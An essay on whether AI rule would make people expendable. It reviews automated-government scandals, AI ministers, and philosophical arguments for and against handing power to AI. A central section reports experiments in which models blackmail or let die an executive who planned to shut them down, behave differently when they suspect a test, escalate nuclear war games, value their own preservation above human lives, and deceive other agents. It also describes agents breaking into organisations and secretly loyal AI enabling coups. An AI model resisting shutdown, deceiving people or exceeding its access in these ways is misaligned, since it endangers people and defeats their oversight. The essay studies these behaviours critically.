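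Gilman (2026), a law review article, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal alongside Robodebt and MiDAS as "robo-adjudication". That label fits the Dutch case least well, because officials used the model to select whom to check and made the final decisions themselves. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back if a parent couldn't prove she had paid a small part of her childcare costs. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

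Parents could object and then go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

Journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed the government, parliament and the courts for breaking basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month.

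### How far the three cases support the argument

None of this software had goals of its own. Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand, and MiDAS stopped making automatic findings of fraud when the director ordered the change. So these cases are not evidence that AI systems seek power or would resist correction.

Cases like Robodebt support the claim that a government can harm people while pursuing a measurable target. The money recovered was easy to count, while wrongful accusations mostly hurt the accused, at least until the lawsuits. But these cases aren't clear examples of sacrificing a few people for a correct total. Robodebt's averaged incomes were wrong, and the scheme didn't save money in the end.

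A more capable AI might have avoided some of these mistakes, for example by asking for weekly payslips or noticing that a student who started work in July had no wages in March. But people inside all three governments pointed out problems, and their superiors carried on. An AI ruler that cared more about recovering money than about avoiding false accusations could likewise know about the errors and accept them.

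Automation let governments accuse large numbers of people with little effort, while each accused person still had to put together a defence. Individual appeals did little to stop this. Policy changed when courts, regulators, journalists or politicians dealt with each scheme as a whole, which took nearly two years in Michigan and more than four in Australia. Under AI rule, none of them could force a change, so a similar error might continue for as long as the ruler tolerated it.

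These three cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often automated government harms people or whether it does so more often than officials working by hand.

### When automation treats people better

In Michigan, automation also helped people whom an official procedure had failed. People with old criminal convictions could ask a court to clear their records, but they had to find out whether they qualified, collect documents and attend a hearing. J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), found that only 6.5% of eligible people had their records cleared within five years of qualifying. Those people's wages rose by more than a fifth within a year, although people who complete such a procedure may also be better placed to find work.

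In April 2023 the state began clearing many eligible convictions automatically. Officials expected more than a million people to have at least one conviction removed. Like MiDAS, the software applied a fixed rule to state records, but people who took no action received a benefit instead of a penalty.

Software might also improve on officials' judgement. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), studied how New York City judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. They calculated that using an algorithm's predictions could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. This was a simulation using past cases, so it doesn't show what would have happened if judges had used the algorithm.

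### AI in public office by late 2026

The most famous AI system in public office is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced as a minister in September 2025. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Rama put Diella in charge of overseeing all public contracts and promised it would be immune to bribes and threats. According to Firstpost, he planned to transfer decisions about contracts from ministries to Diella gradually, but his government had not said how much human oversight there would be. Lawyers also questioned Diella's constitutional status.

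The title of minister suggests more power than Diella has clearly been given. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper from May 2026, still describes Diella's procurement role as something the prime minister had announced. By then, Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, had sued the government, saying she had never agreed to this (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* (Startmag) also describes corruption investigations involving the people who created Diella. People who control an AI minister's software or data can still take bribes, even if the AI itself cannot.

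The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet from January 2026, but only as an adviser. European Union law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

Software already makes many routine decisions about taxes, benefits and licences without such a title. Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, but each decision legally counts as the department head's own. A claimant can challenge the decision, and parliament can repeal the law. Rama could also remove Diella, but an AI ruler in the full sense would not permit its own removal.

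## What current AI models do when people stand in the way of a goal

A language model working as an agent can choose between actions, unlike the software behind Robodebt, so researchers can place it in an invented conflict with people and record what it does. Some of these experiments put a person's life at stake. Others ask a model to rank lives or leave a group of agents to run a town.

### Blackmail and the trapped executive

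Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm and had an ordinary business goal. In the main scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, although nobody had suggested blackmail.

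In a further test, the executive is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and an automatic alert goes out to the emergency services. The firm has given the model the power to cancel alerts so that it can deal with false alarms. When the model faced replacement and its goal also conflicted with the executive's plans, most of the models tested would cancel the alert and let him die. GPT-4.5 wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the alert would keep the executive from wiping the system.

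Instructions not to endanger people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common in the main scenario but did not stop it. Because the instructions prohibited this behavior, the results are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of what people want.

The main criticism is that the researchers built the situation to produce the result. They blocked the harmless ways out and placed the affair next to the threat of replacement, so a model trained on stories could have used the affair because blackmail seemed to fit the plot. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They called the lethal test even more contrived than the blackmail test, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared it with attempts in the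 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often worked without proper controls.

Models may also act differently when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief changed the model's behaviour. But it counts against the reassuring idea that models blackmail people only because they recognise that the scenario is fictional.

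Francesca Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reused the blackmail scenario to test ten models over 66,600 runs. Without any safeguard, the models chose blackmail in about 39% of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1% when they could report a concern to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Many models therefore chose a harmless alternative when they had one, but under AI rule no outside body could order such a pause.

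Newer models do much better on the blackmail test. Anthropic has reported rates at or near zero for its own models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, released in autumn 2025, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4. But the scenario has been public since June 2025, and a company can train a model on similar cases. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. A low rate of blackmail also doesn't establish how a newer model would act if someone's life were at stake.

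### Nuclear crisis games

Lynch and colleagues' scenarios involve one victim and one decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead two nuclear-armed states through a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side was told it was unintended.

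At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war was rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini, by contrast, threatened in another game to launch its weapons at the enemy's population centres. GPT-5.2 apparently gave civilian lives some weight, but not enough to keep it from an action that could easily lead to mass civilian deaths.

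GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A safety test without time pressure would have made it look much more restrained than it was. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios.

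Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, the game had a winner, and some leaders read in their briefings that the opportunity might not come again. The nuclear weapons were only pieces in a game, and a model could treat them that way. The study also had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

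Two follow-ups in August 2026 tested how far the results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, with real countries as the decision-makers. Half of the scenarios concerned how far to escalate a crisis. In these, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a strike most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

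Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne's much higher figure of 95% is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at any point. An average game lasted nearly 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one. The real decisions were not independent, because one strike made another more likely, but the calculation shows how a ruler that seldom makes a catastrophic choice could still be very likely to make one eventually.

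The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose these options more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike.

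*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict over an imaginary resource and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal to discuss an attack is therefore a poor guide to what it would choose if someone described the attack differently.

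### How models value one life against another

An AI ruler that never attacked anyone would still have to decide whom to save. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how models make such trade-offs. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, then looked for a set of utilities that would predict each model's choices. The larger the model, the better the utilities predicted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked.

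To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people involved and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's choices. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both countries, that rate is e raised to (the difference in b divided by a). By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some people.

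The ten-to-one rate is an estimate from many choices, and GPT-4o never had to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If a is 1, a rate of ten corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 in b, and an error of 0.7 in that difference would roughly halve or double the rate. The direction of the preference is more certain than its size, but even the direction is troubling in a system that might one day ration medicine.

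The study also found, reassuringly, that larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which AI gained power by force. But they were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which would matter if those values turned out to be bad.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between 50 outcomes. Sometimes they asked the question directly, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and sometimes they had the model choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with saving a life generally ranked above receiving money. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the rankings of human lives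 and of the AI's own survival were among the least stable.

For example, the researchers tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI against preventing one death in each of seven world regions. When the model was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification above preventing a death in six of the regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none for the other tasks. Testing the model with only the bare question would not have revealed the problem.

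For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. This figure can't be applied directly to GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another, while Mazeika and colleagues worked out how many lives had equal utility. The two groups also tested different models. Still, Trhlik and colleagues' result shows that a single number for how much a model values a life leaves out an important factor, the task the model was doing at the time.

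*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models' economic choices depend on how the options are presented. But *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models choose between risks more consistently, and suggests this may be because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. More stable choices would make an AI ruler easier to predict but not necessarily safer, because a ruler that always maximised expected value might sacrifice a few people whenever that would benefit many others.

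The models might also state a preference without acting on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about public policies and about whose lives to save, by nationality, religion and species. They then asked each model to write essays and other texts for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

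The entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since their entries won about 77% of comparisons when they were told plainly how important it was to do well. When winning would fund something harmful, they did worse work than when nothing was at stake. So the models responded to some consequences, but not to their own rankings of whose lives to save.

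This is good evidence that a stated preference for, for example, Japanese lives would not make a model work harder to save them. It's weaker evidence about a ruler's decisions. Rationing medicine requires choosing between people, as in Mazeika and colleagues' questions, and a model could choose unfairly without making any extra effort.

### Whether models prefer text written by AI

People could also lose out even if no model ranks the value of their lives. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and research papers using written descriptions. In each pair, a person had written one description and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the other. The models mostly favoured the items that AI had described. Jan Kulveit co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

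If AI systems sorted job applications or grant proposals, this bias could disadvantage people who wrote their own. This risk is closer to the worry that people will no longer be needed than to the fear of hostile machines.

The researchers also asked people to choose, because the AI text might have been better. Yu and colleagues disputed that comparison in a published criticism, and the reply by Laurito and colleagues discussed the datasets and the human judges. The name "AI–AI bias" may also be too strong for what the experiment shows. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds no detectable sign that models give extra credit to their own writing. They seem to share a taste for model-written text in general, which could be a matter of style without any loyalty to other AI systems. Applicants might also avoid the disadvantage by using an AI to write their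 applications, which would reduce the immediate harm but give people one more reason to hand over their work.

### Towns run by AI agents

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left AI agents to govern themselves in five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten residents, with jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator. They could talk, trade, steal, hit one another and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade violence, theft, arson and deception. They could change the rules if 70% of those voting agreed. A resident died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

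The towns began with the same rules and resources and differed only in the models that ran the residents.

| Models running the residents | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violent crime, theft or arson, but frequent lies about money |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose throughout the 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with everyone dead within four days |
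| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes and no working government |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Much crime at first, then a levelling-off |

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, counts 180 crimes in the Grok town. The GPT-5-mini town is closer to the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its residents hardly harmed one another, but they didn't cooperate well enough to stay alive. They never voted, so none of them can have died because of a vote.

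The Claude town had no violent acts or theft. It passed 32 additions to its constitution, but 98% of the votes cast were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. It also had the most confirmed deception, which a test that counted only violence and theft would have missed. In 18 cases, a resident begged others for credits, claiming to have none and to be about to shut down, when it still had some according to the records.

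The agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents they lived with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. Two of the Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 recorded offences. An AI system that behaves well alone might therefore behave better or worse when it governs alongside others.

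The residents of these towns were all AI agents, with no real or simulated humans among them, so the deaths show how agents treated one another and managed their own supplies, not how they would treat people under their rule. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town, though they say repeated runs had broadly the same results. They used cheaper models rather than the companies' best, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking.

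Agents also often failed to manage a common supply in an earlier simulation, reported in Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). They shared resources such as the fish in a lake, which recovered each month only if nobody took too much. Even the best model of the time sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

### Words, staged tests and real power

The experiments provide three kinds of evidence, and each can mislead differently. Mazeika and colleagues recorded models' stated preferences. These can expose a bias that a model would deny if asked directly, but they change with the task, and Zhou and Ackerman found that they didn't affect how well a model worked.

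A staged test records an action, which is closer to what matters, but the model may treat it as a test or a story. A model might behave better than usual because it takes the scenario for a test its developers are watching, or worse because it takes it for fiction in which nobody can get hurt. The results for Claude Opus 4 fit the first possibility, while the models that refused to discuss a nuclear strike but would play one out in a game fit the second. Researchers can't correct for these effects without knowing which one is present.

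Staged tests are also better at finding dangerous behaviour than at ruling it out. If a model never chooses blackmail in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would produce no blackmail in nearly 5% of 100-run tests. Developers can run more trials, but an AI ruler would make millions of decisions, many in situations that no tester had thought of.

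Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

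An agent that gets around people to do well on a test is not necessarily willing to kill them, and the companies could still shut these agents down. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No experiment has given a model power that people could not take back, and a model with such power might act differently.

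An AI ruler that nobody could replace might behave better or worse than current models. The threat of replacement was one of the pressures behind the blackmail, and such a ruler would not face it. But if fear of correction had been one of its reasons to behave well, it would lose that reason too. The behaviour of current models shows that training can leave a system willing to sacrifice a person in an invented emergency, and that later training can make at least some of this behaviour rare. It can't show whether removing the threat or removing the fear would have the stronger effect on a system that ruled.

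## Is benevolent AI rule a harm, or an improvement on human rule?

Suppose an AI ruler is kind and competent. It doesn't want people's land, depend on their work or pursue a crude target. People live long, comfortable lives but can never remove it. They are expendable only in the sense that they live at its discretion. Some philosophers think that alone would be a disaster, while other writers think people should aim for something close to this kind of rule.

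### Domination without cruelty

Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that people might survive as pets, if they were lucky, once computers took control. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that becoming a pet would be terrible even with the kindest of owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument step by step. In simplified form, it runs:

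1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. A superintelligence would dominate people even if it were friendly.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second premise comes from Philip Pettit, a leading modern defender of the republican theory of freedom. He defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. Pettit doesn't count the horse as free, because it can do this only for as long as the rider allows.

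Pettit calls interference "arbitrary" if the people it affects have no control over it, even if it is well meant and does them good. A tax inspector interferes with people's choices, but in a working democracy they can challenge her decision and vote out the government that made the rules. Pettit thinks this power to contest decisions makes government compatible with freedom.

Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under a friendly AI even if it consulted them before every decision and listened to their arguments. To be free, citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

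Sparrow considers whether designers could build an AI that was incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Such an AI would protect people's freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a system so limited would really be an agent. The AI's fixed idea of people's interests might also come to differ from their own.

He expects the imbalance of power to affect daily life too. Pettit says that free citizens can look one another in the eye because none of them has to fear or flatter another. People under an AI ruler would have reason to flatter it, and would find it harder to plan if they worried about how it might respond.

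If Sparrow is right, people could reject superintelligence without working out how likely it is to kill them. Luck compares the decision to boarding an aeroplane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. Nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking in which everyone was released after several traumatic days. Luck adds that this reasoning assumes the alternatives are no worse.

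### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks these qualities also make God perfectly good. People could not overthrow such a God or meet him as an equal, so by Sparrow's reasoning he would dominate them. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore wish that God did not exist, even if they believe he does.

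Many people would be glad if a good God existed, including some who don't believe in one. Luck argues that these people have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and he suggests rejecting the first. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", meaning that they are free, but something could still dominate them for the right reasons.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows rich with the help of a friendly superintelligence, becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI is able to act against those interests and stops them. He thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

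Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because children need care and closeness that would otherwise be impossible. He concludes only that domination is sometimes right, and doesn't claim that adults are like children. He also thinks an AI should leave some wrongs alone. It should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly.

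The comparison with God leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while an AI's goodness would depend on how a company or government trained it. Parents also differ from an AI ruler, since they answer to courts and neighbours and their children grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

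Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. Both objections have force. If people understand the system, they will know that particular engineers decided what counts as a right reason to interfere, so everyone else will live under those engineers' judgement. If nobody understands it, nobody can tell a rightful intervention from a wrongful one.

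### A ruler people can dismiss, and one that never interferes

Suppose an AI governs well and voters can dismiss it every four years. If the vote is effective, Sparrow's objection no longer applies, and the arrangement is not AI rule in the full sense. For the vote to be effective, someone other than the AI has to count the ballots, be able to shut the system out of the ministries and power stations, and know how to govern afterwards. The AI must also not be so persuasive that it can win any election it likes.

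This ruler poses a bigger problem for Luck's view. In his second future, people could vote the AI out and then attack the aliens. An AI can protect others from human wrongdoing only if people can't dismiss it as soon as they want to do wrong. Constitutional courts suggest a compromise, since a majority usually can't remove judges for an unwelcome ruling but can change the constitution slowly. A similar delay in dismissing an AI might let it stop a sudden atrocity, but not one that people wanted for decades.

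Suppose that an AI could interfere in anything but never does. People govern themselves, fight their own wars and make their own mistakes. Sparrow still considers them unfree, because being dominated depends on whether the powerful can interfere, even if they don't want to. Luck points out that people would also be unfree under a God who created the world and then left it alone, or if there were a distant alien civilisation that was far more powerful than humanity and entirely benevolent. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed.

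This case is awkward for Sparrow's argument. If people didn't know about the AI, they wouldn't flatter it or worry about it, and their lives would be exactly as they would have been without it, so it is hard to see what they would have lost. A republican can answer that they would have lost security, because only the AI's restraint would keep their lives as they are. That matters a great deal if the restraint might fail. If it could never fail, the remaining objection is that they would be the AI's inferiors, and people differ in how much they care about that.

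Luck notes that Pettit treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree. Pettit also wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. A republican might therefore accept machines as incorruptible officials without giving them final authority.

### The case for handing over power

Some writers think people should want machines to make the final decisions because people make them so badly. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold observe that people are far from reliably friendly to each other. People easily ignore the suffering of strangers, and a powerful AI that copied human standards would amplify this. Price and Vold conclude that, for safety, machines should be morally as well as intellectually better than humans.

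Price and Vold see two problems with this. The "getting started" problem is that people would have to tell the machines what to look for, but people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The "destination" problem is that people might give up their autonomy to moral guardians so skilful that nobody noticed the limits, and end up in "a well-curated moral zoo". Price and Vold add that losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. But people argued for those bans and enforced them on one another, whereas under AI rule they could only have bans imposed on them.

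Both problems already exist on a small scale. An AI that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer and more efficient than the present system, but its designers would have to specify its goals correctly, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted. Sparrow would answer that a good pet owner also makes decisions that are good for the pet.

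Much depends on whom a government's AI systems serve. Jan Kulveit argues that systems serving the institution would leave its leaders with little real power. He also told Davidson that systems aligned to a president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes a longer case for AI rule. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog, as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives three reasons to expect AI to govern better. Developers can train an AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue. A superintelligence would understand difficult questions better than people do. It could also decide quickly enough to deal with dangers that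 develop faster than humans can think.

Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to keep questioning their values, because nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous. Most accepted slavery, torture or the mistreatment of foreigners, and it would be suspicious if the present generation were the first to make no such errors. For example, he suggests that people may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved today's values forever might preserve today's mistakes, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their morality on all later societies.

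He considers keeping people in charge with AI advisers, but thinks they would ignore the advice when it mattered most, just as people who conclude that they should give most of their money to charity seldom do so. He compares a human veto over a wise superintelligence to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison assumes that both sides agree on what counts as winning. Much political disagreement is about which goals to pursue, and being better at achieving goals gives no one a special right to choose them.

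Bentham's Bulldog also thinks current AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to most presidents' if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. Pleasant answers in a conversation are weak evidence for this, because some models that are polite in conversation have, in staged tests, blackmailed an executive or left him to die.

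### Kindness to whom?

Bentham's Bulldog argues that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, since citizens let politicians decide for them. It also excludes children from voting, and few people object. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. But voters can dismiss a politician and children gain the vote when they grow up, whereas people under an AI ruler could not expect to dismiss it or to gain a vote later.

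His larger argument rests on the number of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as computer programs. He expects them to make up nearly all future beings with feelings. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human, though he warns against taking the figure too literally. If humans stayed in charge, they might mistreat these minds on an enormous scale. He therefore thinks handing power to AI would reduce total disenfranchisement, even if people lose their say.

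One of his proposals is to give digital minds the vote. They would then make nearly all decisions because they would vastly outnumber people. A person outvoted a quadrillion to one would have little more influence than the subject of a dictatorship, even though the system looks more liberal. Programs are also easy to copy, so whoever controlled the computers could create an electorate of their choosing.

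Nobody knows whether computer programs can be conscious. If they can, an AI ruler that cared equally about everyone might be less kind to humans than it sounds. Suppose it adds up welfare, there are a quadrillion digital minds for each human, and the average digital life goes as well as the average human one. Humanity then accounts for about a quadrillionth of total welfare, and the ruler would accept human extinction in exchange for anything that raised total digital welfare by more than that fraction. People would be expendable to it even though it was neither cruel nor biased.

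Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise to avoid such conflicts, in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. This resembles the marginal case in which people run the Earth but have no say beyond it. The compromise would give most people what they want, if the AI systems kept to it after it became inconvenient.

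His view of the stakes also affects how much risk seems worthwhile. He guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. He expects that if people stay in charge, nobody will steer the future towards any moral goal, and that the result would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. By these estimates, human control would achieve less than 1% of what is possible. If a failed handover were worth nothing, a handover with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of failure would still be worth at least twice as much as keeping control.

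Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and waiting to improve the odds would make sense even if his numbers were right. But whether the gamble seems worth taking depends heavily on the guesses. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and doesn't think they are missing 99% of what matters, has no reason to accept anything like those odds.

### The record of human government

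Luck's aeroplane passengers might accept even a bad flight if they were escaping from something worse. The record of human rule is poor enough that AI rule might be a similar escape. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers killed in battle. Many scholars consider his total too high, but some of the best-documented cases are enormous by themselves. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's people in under four years.

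Rulers' incompetence and pride have killed people on the same scale as their hatred. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests and the state took grain that villagers needed to eat. The resulting famine killed an estimated 15 million to 55 million people. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued it. A ruler that was kind, competent and free of vanity would have changed course.

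The same record also supports Sparrow. Rummel attributed little more than 1% of the killing to democracies, and concluded that governments kill more when fewer people can restrain them. An AI ruler would be the least restrained government in history. A machine without ambition, fear or a desire for revenge might be safe if those motives are why unrestrained human rulers kill, but it might not be if rulers kill mainly because nobody can stop them once they make a mistake or adopt a terrible goal.

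A rough calculation shows how confident people would need to be that a handover to AI would be safe. Rummel's total averages about 1.9 million deaths a year. If a handover carried even a 1% risk of killing everyone now alive, the expected number of deaths would be about 82 million, as many as governments killed in 42 years at that rate. A handover that ended mass killing might therefore save lives in the long run despite that risk. But most people today live under governments far less murderous than the worst of the twentieth century, so the exchange looks worse for them. Extinction would also prevent the recovery that has followed every human atrocity so far.

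### A few people with obedient AI

The alternative to benevolent AI rule may be a few people using aligned AI to rule everyone else, rather than ordinary democracy. An AI that reliably did what its operators wanted would not seize power for itself, but it could enable them to seize it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) weigh this danger against takeover by misaligned AI, and consider it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power.

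In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that remained when the army and civil service adopted them. Or a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup.

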